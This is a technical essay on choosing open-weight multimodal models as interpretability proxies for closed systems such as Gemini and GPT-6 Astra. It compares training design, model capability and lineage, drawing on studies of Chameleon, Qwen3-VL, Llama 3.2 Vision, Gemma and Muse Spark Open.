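The main result for choosing a proxy is that models can perform the same task by different routes. A researcher who had studied only LLaVA-OneVision would have concluded that the end-of-image marker is unimportant, which is wrong for Chameleon. This is the strongest argument for matching the proxy's training design to the target's, but it does not show which group a closed target belongs to.

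### Three possible causes

Serra and colleagues propose that three features jointly produce the gate. First, a model that must generate both images and text may keep them in separate regions of the residual stream. Second, a model trained from scratch has no existing text geometry for images to fit into, unlike one that starts from a language model. Third, a tokenizer like Chameleon's, which encodes local colour and texture more than meaning, leaves a wide gap between image tokens and text that the model has to bridge.

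Their models do not separate these explanations:

| Model | Learns to generate images? | Trained from scratch? | Low-level image tokenizer? | Narrow gate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emu3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, weaker |
| Janus | Yes | No | No | No |
| VILA-U | Yes | No | No | No |
| LLaVA-OneVision | No | No | No | No |
| Pixtral | No | No | No | No |

Janus and VILA-U show that learning to generate images is not enough. Training from scratch and a low-level tokenizer always occur together, so either could be the cause, or both could be necessary. Serra and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test native models with higher-level, continuous image encodings, such as MiMo-V2.5, which An and colleagues count as native although it outputs only text. *PACE* (2026) reports that encoder-free models tolerate the removal of most image tokens better than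 Qwen3-VL does, but this measures redundancy among image tokens, not the role of the end-of-image marker.

Emu3 poses a further difficulty because its public variants were specialised. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned the image-generating variant themselves on image questions, captions and instructions. Their version scored 0.57 on VQAv2, whereas *Emu3* reports 75.1 out of 100 for Emu3-Chat, the official question-answering variant. Part of what they measured may therefore reflect how an image generator learns to answer questions during brief fine-tuning. Repeating the knockout on Emu3-Chat would help to settle this.

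An experiment on a different mechanism shows how to isolate one cause. Hegde and colleagues suspected that codebooks contribute to hallucinated objects. They froze the language model and the CLIP encoder of LLaVA-1.6 and trained two replacement projectors on the same 50,000 captions for 2,000 steps. One passed the image vectors through a codebook and the other kept them continuous. With the codebook, the model answered "yes" to 85.5% of questions about whether an object was present, and removing the first layer's attention output cut this to 14.1%. With the continuous projector, the same removal cut the rate from 13.7% to 8.7%. The projectors also differed slightly in form, a linear map against a two-layer network, but this comparison isolates the codebook's effect far better than one between finished models from different laboratories.

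A similar test of the narrow gate would require training small models from scratch that differ only in their tokenizer or only in whether they learn to generate images. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models, which suggests that a well-funded group could afford this.

Hegde and colleagues also warn against treating native models as one class. They added noise to the image vectors in 25 models and tracked how far the residual stream moved from its normal course. In Chameleon-7B, the disturbance began in the first eight layers and was still large in the second half of the network. VILA-U behaved like Chameleon. Emu3-Chat showed the early disturbance, but it faded. Chameleon therefore resembles Emu3 but not VILA-U on the narrow gate, and VILA-U but not Emu3 on this circuit. A proxy may match the target on one mechanism but not another.

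The cause of the gate determines which closed systems should have one. If training from scratch is enough, Gemini 3 Pro is a reasonable candidate, provided Google mixed images and text from the beginning. If the model must also learn to generate images, the gate is less likely in a system that returns only text, such as GPT-6 Astra, and more likely in Gemini Omni. If a low-level tokenizer is necessary, outsiders have almost no evidence for judging which systems have the gate, because none of these developers has disclosed how images enter its model.

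### Whether later training removes the gate

Even a perfect match in pretraining might not be enough, because brief fine-tuning can change how a model passes information from image to text. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while preventing the text from attending to the end-of-image marker. The models learned to send image information through other positions. By the end, their scores with the marker blocked approached their normal scores, which had barely changed. The fine-tuning took one pass through the data in batches of 128, or fewer than 120 updates.

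A developer would have little reason to block the marker, except perhaps to make a model more robust. Serra and colleagues also ran ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, and the gate remained. This is mildly reassuring for anyone using Chameleon as a proxy, but such a brief run is weak evidence about the long post-training that commercial systems receive. If so few updates can reroute the information when training requires it, a target model could have started with a narrow gate and lost it before release.

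### Are these models too old and weak?

Chameleon and Emu3 date from 2024 and were not especially strong even then. Chameleon-7B scores 0.51 on VQAv2, against 0.80 for LLaVA-OneVision. It also tends to answer "no" when asked about objects, which is a serious fault in a proxy for how good systems process images. Critics can reasonably suspect that the gate results from the models' weakness, and that a more capable model would read images through many positions.

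The figures from Serra and colleagues count against the simplest version of this suspicion, because weakness does not predict the gate among the models compared here. Janus has only 1.3 billion parameters and matches Chameleon-7B's 0.51 on VQAv2, yet it has no gate. Chameleon-34B answers more questions correctly than the 7B model, but blocking its marker still destroys its captions. Emu3 and VILA-U caption COCO pictures about equally well, at 0.63 and 0.61, by different routes.

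A weak model can also be a good subject for a task that it performs well. In the animal test, Chameleon-7B's output representations sorted photographs by class almost as well as LLaVA-OneVision's did, with χ at 0.46 against 0.50. Researchers can therefore use Chameleon to study how a jointly trained network gets from a photograph to the word "dog", but not how a model works through a dense chart in several steps, because a model that fails at a task has no working mechanism to find. They should report the proxy's score on the exact task before interpreting its internals, and leave out the examples it gets wrong unless they are studying the errors.

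This reply shows that Chameleon names animals through a gate, but not that a much stronger jointly trained model would. The study's only comparison across sizes is between two Chameleon models. Testing newer shared-vocabulary designs, such as the one in *LongCat-Next* (2026), could show whether the gate is peculiar to the models of 2024. The knockout takes little compute, since Serra and colleagues ran their experiments on a single 40-gigabyte GPU, with a second one for Chameleon-34B.

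## The case for the strongest and best-studied open models

Closed frontier systems can do many things with images that Chameleon and Emu3 can't. The open-weight models described in Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) come closer to matching them. They take up to 256,000 tokens of mixed text, images and video, and Alibaba trained them partly on examples of operating software through its graphical interface. A researcher who wants to trace how a model gets from a screenshot to a click needs a model that can do that task. The second rule for choosing a proxy therefore puts capability ahead of how the developer built the model.

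The other half of the argument is replication. A mechanism that researchers find in one network may be an accident of its starting weights or its data. If the same mechanism appears in networks with other encoders and other language models, an accident is less likely, and there is more reason to expect the mechanism in a closed network. Most existing studies examine encoder-plus-projector models, so researchers can compare findings across those models. Tools made for one model's weights also accumulate for models of this type.

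### Llama 3.2 Vision: images outside the sequence

Meta's model card, *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, lists versions of the model with 11 and 90 billion parameters that take text and images and return text. Meta added parts to its text-only Llama 3.1 and trained those parts on 6 billion image-text pairs.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the underlying series, explains the method. The encoder describes each patch with 7,680 numbers, which combine its final features with those of five earlier layers to preserve detail about where things are. Meta then inserted a cross-attention layer after every fourth layer of the text model. In simplified form, each inserted layer updates the residual stream at text position t by

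hₜ ← hₜ + Σⱼ αₜⱼ W xⱼ

where xⱼ is the encoder's vector for patch j, αₜⱼ is the attention that position t pays to it, and W is a learned matrix.

To build Llama 3.2 Vision, Meta froze the weights of the Llama 3.1 text model and trained only the image encoder and the cross-attention layers. Before tuning the model for conversation, Meta swapped in the instruction-tuned version of the text model and froze that too. *Llama Herd Expands*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that Llama 3.2 Vision therefore responds to text alone exactly as Llama 3.1 does. Any circuit that researchers have found in Llama 3.1 is also present in the vision model for text prompts. When a prompt includes an image, the same weights receive different inputs, and the circuit may or may not still operate.

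This model's residual stream has no image positions for researchers to read or patch, but other measurements are easier. The vectors xⱼ are the same at every depth, so a researcher can set the sum above to zero at one layer and measure what the text took from the picture at that layer. The weights αₜⱼ also show which patches each word drew on. Nota AI's *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (2025) reports that these weights are sparse, and that the early layers select most of the visual features, with little variation in later layers.

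### The Qwen-VL line: images added to a text model

Alibaba's first Qwen-VL already combined an encoder, a connector and a language model. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the connector used cross-attention with a set of learned queries. Unlike Llama's cross-attention layers, the connector sat in front of the language model, so image vectors still entered the model's input sequence. Alibaba trained the encoder and connector first, then trained the language model with them in a second stage.

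Qwen3-VL uses a simpler connector, a two-layer network that merges each 2-by-2 block of patches into one vector, so a 16-by-16 grid takes up 64 positions. But the image now enters at four depths. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a technique called DeepStack, which takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the image positions in the first three layers of the language model:

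hᵢ ← hᵢ + vᵢ,ₗ for layers l = 1, 2 and 3

Here vᵢ,ₗ is the extra image vector for position i at layer l. If researchers use activation patching to replace only the input vectors of a dog photograph with those of a cat, the extra vectors still come from the dog. They have to replace all four sets, or patch after the third layer.

Alibaba built Qwen3-VL from finished Qwen3 text models and a pretrained encoder, rather than training it on mixed data from the start. It first trained only the connector, on 67 billion tokens. It then trained all the parts together on about 2.1 trillion tokens of text, images and video, in three stages with increasingly long sequences, so the language model's weights could adapt to images, unlike Llama's.

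Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose weights Alibaba released in December 2026, is the newest open model in the family. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) says it brings the latest Qwen architecture to a model meant for local use. The model's ability to accept images does not show when images entered its training, so researchers should not treat it as a jointly trained proxy on that basis alone.

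Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Alibaba's largest model, its November flagship, has 2.4 trillion parameters and that its weights are closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships. The model is almost 70 times the size of the open Qwen4 model.

### What the image positions contain

Researchers often read an image position with the logit lens, which multiplies the vector at that position by the model's output matrix and lists the highest-scoring vocabulary entries. Another method compares the vector with the model's input embeddings. Both methods use isolated tokens as the reference, whereas *LatentLens* uses words in context. It runs about 3 million picture captions through each language model and stores the word vectors from eight layers. It then ranks the stored vectors by cosine similarity to the vector at an image position and describes the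 position with the five closest words. For example, one patch of a church tower matched "clocks" in a caption about a large tower.

GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five words fitted the image. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers studied, it rated 68% of image positions as interpretable with this method, 32% with input embeddings and 24% with the logit lens. The standard was lenient, because a word for something elsewhere in the picture also counted. But GPT-5 applied it to all three methods, and its verdicts agreed substantially with human ones on 1,020 examples. So some earlier evidence that image positions are hard to read was a result of the method used, which is a reason to be careful about relying on accumulated findings.

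Nine of the 15 models came from a controlled experiment in which the researchers paired three language models with three image encoders, froze both, and trained only the projector between them. One encoder, DINOv2, had been trained on images without any text, and its image positions were still consistently interpretable, so the result doesn't require an encoder trained on text. Image vectors entering the first layer also tended to resemble text vectors from middle layers, often 8 to 16, more than text vectors from the first layer. The projector's output seems closer to a word already interpreted in context than to a raw word.

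Among the six ready-made models, the rates varied widely:

| Model | Image positions rated interpretable |
|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | 86% |
| Molmo-72B | 78% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55–62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 33–35% |

Size alone does not explain the low figures, since the largest model has the second-highest rate. The authors do not identify the cause. They also did not test whether the models use the content the method finds, so the result shows only what image positions resemble.

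### How a count reaches the answer

Experiments on counting provide causal evidence and the clearest support for choosing capable models. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) made pairs of simple images that differed only in the number of black dots. They patched activations between the two images in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and recorded how often the answer changed to the other image's count.

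Before layer 15 of the model's 28 layers, the copied vectors had the most effect at the image positions. From layer 15, their effect there fell sharply, while their effect at the last position in the prompt rose to a peak at layer 23. The count therefore moves from the image positions to the last position in roughly layers 15 to 22. Vectors copied at the words of the question had almost no effect.

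The researchers then patched individual attention heads and found that 43 of 784 had an appreciable effect. Some attended mainly to the image, while others processed information that earlier layers had already collected. One head in layer 26 gave only 3% of its attention to the image, yet the top word decoded from its output was the correct count 55% of the time.

An intervention gave some further support. Fine-tuning on 8,000 images of dots and polygons raised the model's accuracy at counting objects in realistic pictures from 73.5% to 79.8%. When the researchers also adjusted attention in the layers and heads they had identified, accuracy reached 84.8%.

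The same shift in influence from the image positions to the last prompt position appeared in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the influence of the image positions also declined, but the last prompt position did not take over. LLaVA-1.5 counted the dots correctly only 24% of the time, compared with 76% for Qwen2.5-VL. Che and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5's counting circuit never developed fully in training. If so, a researcher who chose LLaVA-1.5 as a proxy would have missed a mechanism that better models share.

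### Tracing circuits with transcoders

Patching shows where information matters but not what it represents. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, tried to recover both in Google's open-weight Gemma-3-4B. They trained a transcoder for each of its 34 MLPs. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the vector it receives, whereas a transcoder imitates what the MLP does to that vector:

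TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec, where z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc))

The list z has 163,840 entries in each layer, and TopK keeps only the 48 largest. Replacing every MLP with its transcoder gives a copy of the model in which the researchers could follow individual features. They fixed the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts at their values for one prompt, which makes the copy linear around that prompt. The effect of feature s on a later feature t is then

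A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is how active s is and w is the strength of the connection. People then grouped related features by hand into a readable circuit.

Most features belonged to one modality until about layer 20, where features that combined visual and verbal meaning began to appear. To test a circuit, the researchers gave the model a picture of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet", suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth. The later features and the model's answer then changed to Earth. The researchers also examined why the model miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand. Features for "hand" strongly activated a circuit for "five", which outweighed the visual evidence for six.

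These results are less secure than those on counting because they come from one model and the researchers judged the interventions qualitatively. The researchers also intervened on the transcoder copy rather than on Gemma itself, which adds a step to any inference about a closed system. Training the transcoders took about 60 hours on eight H100 GPUs, which is a practical reason to keep using a model that already has such tools.

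### Pictures and words use mostly different parts

Research on text models would transfer almost directly to multimodal models if they handled pictures with the same components they use for text. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, using image and text versions of five tasks: counting, arithmetic, spatial order, factual recall and sentiment. In the counting task, the model received either a picture of objects or a list of their names, followed by a question about how many there were of one kind.

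For each version they estimated how much every attention head and MLP neuron mattered, and kept the smallest set that preserved over 80% of the model's performance. They measured the overlap between the image and text sets as the number of shared components divided by the number in either set, and corrected it for chance:

corrected overlap = (observed − random) / (1 − random)

On average, the two versions shared only 18% of their components. The overlap was close to zero at the positions holding the picture or list, 12% at the question, and 38% at the position that produces the answer.

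Different components can still do the same job, so the researchers also swapped parts of the circuits between the picture and list versions. The circuits worked about as well with swapped components at the question or answer positions, but swapping the components that process the picture or list reduced performance to the level of random components. The networks therefore process the two inputs differently and then use the results in similar ways.

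As a result, images take longer to reach a useful form. Image vectors came to resemble the matching text vectors only in later layers, after the model had passed on much of their information. Copying image vectors from later layers back into earlier ones raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the gap between the image and text versions.

This limits what any proxy can show. If image and text versions of a task share only 18% of their components within one network, there is little reason to expect a list of heads from Qwen to match one from GPT-6 Astra. Claims about function are more likely to transfer, as with Trott's attention heads.

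### The strongest models are not the best studied

The rule combines two criteria that often select different models. The studies above mostly use models small enough for a university laboratory:

| Study | Models | Largest model | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LatentLens* | 15 | 72 billion parameters | Similarity to text vectors |
| Che and colleagues | 4 | 8 billion | Activation patching |
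| Yang and colleagues | 1 | 4 billion | Feature patching in a transcoder copy |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 3 | 12 billion | Exchanged circuits, patching between layers |

None of these studies examined the largest version of Qwen3-VL, which has 235 billion parameters. Nikankin and colleagues kept to simple tasks because the open models of 2025 struggled with harder visual reasoning. The evidence therefore covers naming, counting and short questions much better than the advanced abilities that motivate the rule. A researcher who moves to the newest open model gains those abilities but has to rebuild most of the tools.

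### How many independent confirmations?

Fifteen models provide less evidence than fifteen independent tests if they have much in common. The nine controlled models in *LatentLens* contain only three language models, so they amount to three tests of any pattern that depends on the language model alone. Suppose that a general mechanism would appear in every model and an accidental one in half of them. Nine independent confirmations would favour the general explanation by 2⁹, or 512 to 1, but three would favour it by only 8 to 1. All nine models also share a training recipe, so we can't tell from them whether the result depends on that recipe.

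Model names can hide this kind of overlap. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 both use Qwen language models. In the counting result, two of the three models with the full handover are Qwen models, and the third, InternVL3.5, is the successor to the Qwen-based InternVL3. LLaVA-1.5, where the handover was incomplete, has a language model descended from Llama. Its weakness may explain the difference, as Che and colleagues suggest, but so may its ancestry. Testing a capable model with no Qwen ancestry would help to separate these explanations.

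A shared design does not guarantee a shared mechanism either. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) studied nine models that receive image features both at the input and at later layers. They changed the colour of one object in a photograph, supplied the edited image through only one of these routes, and asked what colour the object was. In the original DeepStack model, edits through the later layers changed 63% of answers, and edits through the input changed 5%. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, edits through the input changed 65 to 74% of answers, and edits through the later layers changed none.

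Seven of the nine models were Qwen3-VL or descended from it, and all seven relied mainly on the input. Du and colleagues describe the seven as a lineage, not as independent architectures. Counting them as independent results would have suggested a general rule, to which the original DeepStack model is an exception.

Even models within the family differed. When blurring reduced the accuracy of both the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models at identifying the direction of stripes by 50 percentage points, restoring sharp features at the later layers recovered 48 points in the larger model and only 8 in the smaller one.

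Text-only ancestry raises a further problem. In the controlled *LatentLens* models, the language model never changed, so the projector had to produce vectors that a text model could already use. Those vectors' resemblance to text is therefore not very surprising. Chameleon's image and text vectors are nearly perpendicular on average, so the same method might find fewer good matches there.

The use of largely separate components for images and text does not seem to require starting from a text-only model. Nikankin and colleagues describe Gemma 3's language model as trained on images from the start, while Qwen2-VL's began as a text model, and they found this separation in both. However, Gemma 3 is only one model, so the evidence is weak.

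### If the target has the same design

Defenders of the rule can reply that shared ancestry matters less if the target belongs to the same broad family. Fifteen encoder-plus-projector models are a poor sample of multimodal networks in general, but they may be the right sample for studying a closed system built that way. None of the developers discussed earlier has ruled out that design for its current models.

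Good performance also does not rule out that a closed model learned vision after text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that a 405-billion-parameter version, whose text model was frozen during vision training, scored 64.5 on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, compared with 56.4 for OpenAI's GPT-4V and 69.1 for GPT-4o. A model that learned vision after text could therefore compete with closed systems in 2024. Developers also have an economic reason to reuse an expensive text model rather than train a new one from scratch.

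Google disclosed that Gemini 3 Pro's pretraining data included images, audio and video. This is evidence against this history, but it is weaker than it may appear, because "pretraining" can include training that starts from a finished text model. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* uses the word for all four of its multimodal stages, which start that way. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, but it could still have been trained on text first, with images added later in the same run.

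The reply makes these proxies reasonable, but it doesn't show that any particular target resembles them. If the guess about the target's design is wrong, some findings are less likely to apply to it than others. The handover in layers 15 to 22 of Qwen2.5-VL is one of these, because it concerns the path from image positions to the answer, and the narrow gate in Chameleon shows that this path can differ between designs. The finding that models answer in similar ways after processing a picture or a text depends less on that path, and it held both in a model trained first on text and in one trained with images from the start.

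## The case for open models released by developers of closed ones

Researchers who choose a proxy by matching the training design, or by taking the strongest open model, still have to guess how the closed model works inside. Its developer can remove part of that guesswork by releasing an open model that shares something with it. The shared part may be as small as a tokenizer or as large as the pretrained weights, and the strength of any inference from the open model to the closed one depends on what they share.

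Shared weights make the best case. Suppose a developer pretrains one base model and then trains two finished models from it, releasing one and keeping the other closed. Their weights are

θ_P = θ_B + Δ_P for the proxy, and θ_T = θ_B + Δ_T for the target

where θ_B stands for the base model's weights and each Δ for the changes that later training made. The two models then differ only by Δ_P − Δ_T. They have the same architecture, the same random starting weights and the same pretraining data, which are the three things by which Trott describes a trained model. A researcher no longer has to know which of them a mechanism depends on, provided that pretraining produced the mechanism and later training left it alone. Even a claim about a particular layer or attention head has a fair chance of transferring, which is not true of two models that different companies trained separately.

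### A closed model with an open sibling

Meta has released a model that comes close to this case. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (15 October 2026) describes a natively multimodal network with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active per token. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by a team at Meta, links the network to two closed models. Its title identifies the network as Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta released in August, and its text says the network shares a base model with Muse Spark 1.3, released in September. If both statements are right, versions 1.2 and 1.3 share that base and differ only in later training.

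Meta reports one deliberate change, additional safety post-training. The PyTorch team explains that people will run the open model on its own, without the guardrails that surround a hosted service. Muse Spark Open may therefore have learned to refuse requests that a separate filter would stop in the closed product. This makes it a doubtful proxy for how Muse Spark 1.3 refuses requests, despite the common base. The extra training has much less to do with tasks such as naming the animal in a photograph. Brief fine-tuning rerouted image information in Chameleon, but only when Serra and colleagues blocked the usual route, and there is no obvious reason why safety training would block it.

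The inputs and outputs also match fairly well. Muse Spark Open accepts text, images, audio, and video with its soundtrack, and Meta advertises no image or speech output. The software company Mixpeek lists the same inputs for the closed Muse Spark, plus PDF documents, and lists text as the only output. OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, leaves audio out of its list of inputs for version 1.2. The omission may reflect OpenRouter's interface rather than the model, but version 1.3 is the safer target for a study of sound.

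Meta does not appear to have released the common base. *What Muse Spark Open's 816B size means for developers* (Owen, 2026) relays a launch post from the model-hosting company Hugging Face that describes two checkpoints, one with 16 bits per parameter and one with about 4. Both seem to be finished models, because they differ in numerical precision and users can't switch off the model's reasoning. A mechanism that came from the base is probably also in Muse Spark 1.3, but one that came from the extra safety training probably isn't. Researchers can't directly check which kind they have found without the base checkpoint.

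### What "natively multimodal" turned out to mean

The open weights also reveal details of the closed models that Meta had not disclosed when it launched the first Muse Spark. According to Owen, each layer of Muse Spark Open has 256 experts, and the router picks eight of them for each token. The experts hold about 97% of the parameters. The model has an image encoder and a separate audio encoder, which turns each second of sound into 12.5 tokens. Text, image and audio tokens share one context window, so images take up positions in the sequence, unlike in a cross-attention model.

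Muse Spark 1.3 very probably has the same parts, since it has the same base. One design therefore has nearly all the probability in the earlier sum over the target's possible designs. This is not true of any other closed system discussed so far.

The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* described the original closed model at its launch as a "native multimodal reasoning model", and Meta calls the open one "natively multimodal". Google had already used the phrase for Gemma 4, which has separate encoders. Muse Spark shows that the label is also compatible with separate encoders in a commercial system that was closed when Meta built it. A researcher therefore can't assume that a target model has Chameleon's design just because it is called natively multimodal.

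A shared developer is not enough to establish lineage, as the same example shows. Chameleon, Llama 3.2 Vision and Muse Spark all came from Meta, but each has a different fusion design. Choosing Chameleon as a proxy for Muse Spark because Meta made both would therefore be a mistake. Muse Spark should not have Chameleon's narrow gate if the gate depends on Chameleon's low-level image tokenizer, but it might if training from scratch on mixed data is enough to produce the gate. Meta has not disclosed when images entered the base model's training.

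Muse Spark 1.2 was a closed model from August to October 2026. Anyone with enough hardware can now block the positions around an image in its open version and see whether Chameleon or LLaVA-OneVision would have been the better proxy. This would be the first direct check of these proxies on a model that had been sold as a closed service.

### Muse Glimmer and what distillation copies

Most laboratories could more easily work with Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a dense model (one without experts) that has about 30 billion parameters and runs on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. It accepts text, images and silent video. The image encoder has 2 billion parameters in 50 layers, and the language model has 28 billion in 52. As in Qwen3-VL, the dog photograph takes up 64 positions in the language model. A study that starts at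 those positions would miss almost half of the layers that the image passes through.

The reason to choose Glimmer is that it derives from Muse Spark. NVIDIA (2026), which hosts Glimmer, describes it as distilled from that model but does not explain how Meta did this. Glimmer's ability with images gives little reason to prefer it over Gemma 4 31B or Qwen3.6-27B. On MMMU Pro, a set of difficult questions about images, Hugging Face lists scores of 74 for Glimmer, 73 for Gemma and 75 for Qwen.

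In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The standard version minimises

L = − Σ_y p_T(y | x) log p_S(y | x)

where x is the prompt, y runs over the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the probabilities that teacher and student give to each possible next token. Shown the dog photograph, a teacher might give "dog" 90%, "wolf" 8% and "cat" almost nothing. The student learns from all of these numbers, so it picks up that this animal looks more like a wolf than a cat, which the bare label "dog" would not convey. Some developers use a simpler version in which the teacher writes answers and the student trains on the text.

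The formula includes only outputs, so two students that produce the same probabilities have the same loss, even if only one resembles the teacher internally. For example, if the teacher collected the animal's identity at an end-of-image marker, a student could read it directly from the image positions without increasing its loss. Such differences occur in practice. Emu3 and VILA-U caption photographs about equally well but use different internal mechanisms.

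Defenders of distilled proxies can reasonably answer that Emu3 and VILA-U match only in their average scores. A distilled student has to match its teacher's probabilities on a vast number of prompts, including those where the teacher is wrong. If student and teacher both count five fingers on a six-fingered hand and give low-confidence answers for the same photographs of huskies, they are more likely to follow a similar procedure than two models that merely score the same. This evidence supports claims about what a mechanism does much more than claims about where in the network it is located.

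Differences in architecture may also limit how closely Glimmer's internals resemble its teacher's. Glimmer has no experts and no router, so if its teacher was built like Muse Spark Open, anything the teacher does by choosing between experts has to happen differently in Glimmer. Some other training methods would give a researcher more reason to expect similar internals. A developer can train the student to match the teacher's internal vectors at chosen layers, or make the student by cutting parts out of the teacher and training what remains. Neither Hugging Face nor NVIDIA reports that Meta used either method.

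NVIDIA lists Glimmer's image encoder as frozen, which suggests that Meta kept the encoder's weights fixed while training the rest of the model. Meta labels Glimmer's 16-bit weights "Base model" on its download page, which could mislead anyone looking for a checkpoint from before post-training. "Base" seems to mean the uncompressed version from which Meta made the smaller files, because Hugging Face runs the same weights as a chat assistant that calls tools and has adjustable reasoning strength.

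Owen reports that Muse Spark Open uses Glimmer's tokenizer, vocabulary and image-encoder design. A research group could therefore develop an experiment on Glimmer and rent a large server only for the decisive test on Muse Spark Open. Researchers could also directly measure what distillation copies by patching the same pairs of animal photographs in both models and comparing where the answer switches. They would have to account for the possibility that the teacher was a different version of Muse Spark.

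### Gemma 4's link to Gemini

Google's Gemma 4 models are the obvious proxies for Gemini by lineage, but their documented connection is weaker than Muse Spark Open's. El Abd and colleagues cite the first Gemma report, from 2024, whose title describes the models as based on Gemini research and technology. They also give three links specific to Gemma 4. It uses the Gemini 2.5 tokenizer and goes through the same safety evaluations as Gemini. Google also trained the larger models with a method from the Gemini 2.5 project that keeps a run going on fewer chips when some fail.

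Of these, only the tokenizer matters much for comparing mechanisms. It splits a question into the same pieces for both models, which makes it easier to design matched prompts. Each model still learns its own vector for every piece, so a direction that means "dog" in Gemma 4 has no particular meaning in Gemini 2.5. The method for surviving chip failures affects how long training takes but not the training objective. Safety tests measure only behaviour, so passing the same ones doesn't show how either model produces that behaviour.

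El Abd and colleagues do not state that Gemma 4 shares weights with Gemini or that Google distilled one from the other. They call Gemma 4's pretraining similar to Gemma 3's, so it may include steps that they don't describe again. The claim that Gemma 4 is a small Gemini remains a guess unless Google documents shared weights or distillation.

The family also mixes fusion designs, so a researcher cannot infer from lineage whether a Gemini model has separate encoders. The largest Gemma, with 31 billion parameters, does not accept audio, so a researcher who wants to study how Gemini 3 Pro processes speech would have to use one of the three smaller models that do.

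One advantage of Gemma 4 over the Muse models is that Google DeepMind released both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, so researchers can run the same ablation on each and see whether a mechanism existed before post-training. They can also treat the earlier findings on Gemma 3 as hypotheses about Gemma 4, although Yang and colleagues' transcoders would need retraining.

The table compares the three options. The memory figures cover the weights alone, at 16 bits per parameter.

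| | Muse Spark Open | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented link to a closed model | Same base model as Muse Spark 1.3 | Distilled from Muse Spark | Tokenizer of Gemini 2.5 |
| Separate encoders | Image and audio | Image | Image |
| Checkpoint from before post-training | None listed | None listed | Yes |
| Memory for the weights | About 1.5 terabytes | About 60 gigabytes | About 64 gigabytes |
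| Licence | Muse Model License | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

### Where lineage runs out

The most serious objection to choosing by lineage is that it works only for some targets. The Muse and Gemma models have no documented link to GPT-6 Astra or to Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, but they handle only text, so they have no image or sound pathway to study. Owen notes that Muse Spark Open uses a conversation format that gpt-oss introduced. This shows how easily companies adopt each other's conventions, but is not evidence of shared weights or data. A researcher who uses Muse Spark Open to learn about GPT-6 Astra has to defend the choice on the grounds that the model is strong.

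An open model may also have no documented link to its developer's best model. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026) reports that Meta considers the open model less capable than its closed Muse Wonder, released three days earlier. Meta has documented a base shared by the open model and Muse Spark 1.3, but has not documented one shared with Muse Wonder, so applying findings about the open model to Muse Wonder requires a separate argument.

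Cost is the main practical obstacle. Meta advertises that two Mac Studio desktop computers, with 512 gigabytes of memory each, can hold the model. That leaves about 10 bits for each of the 816 billion parameters, so the desktop version must be compressed. Owen relays Hugging Face's judgement that the 4-bit checkpoint loses a negligible amount of accuracy. But even if the answers stay accurate, compression could shift the internal vectors that a probe or sparse autoencoder reads. Careful researchers would confirm an important result at 16 bits. Hugging Face ran the 16-bit version on four servers with eight H200 GPUs each, and the 4-bit version on a single server of newer GPUs.

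Several companies rent out access to Muse Spark Open, which is the cheapest way to use it. This doesn't help with interpretability if the service returns only text, because the researcher has no more access than a closed model's customers do. Renting GPUs to run the model costs more but gives the researcher access to its internals.

The experts also make some experiments harder. When a researcher patches in a vector from another run, the router may send the token to different experts in that layer or later ones. A small change can then have a sudden effect, and the researcher has to record which experts were used to understand why. Training transcoders would also take a lot of compute, because Muse Spark Open uses roughly ten times as many parameters per token as the Gemma model that Yang and colleagues studied.

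Licence terms are a smaller concern. Meta describes the Muse Model License as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Muse Glimmer and Gemma 4 use Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone modify and share the weights. This is useful in interpretability because researchers who remove a component from a network can share the altered version with other groups that want to test it. Anyone planning to publish an altered copy of Muse Spark Open should read its licence first.

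Muse Spark Open was less than two months old at the start of December 2026, so researchers have had little time to study its internals, whereas they have published experiments on the Qwen and LLaVA models for years. For now, a group that chooses Muse Spark Open gets the best-documented link to a closed multimodal system but has to do most of the groundwork itself. This makes it a good choice for studying Muse Spark 1.3 but a poor one for studying how image-reading models work in general.

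## Whether the way images and sound enter changes the mechanism

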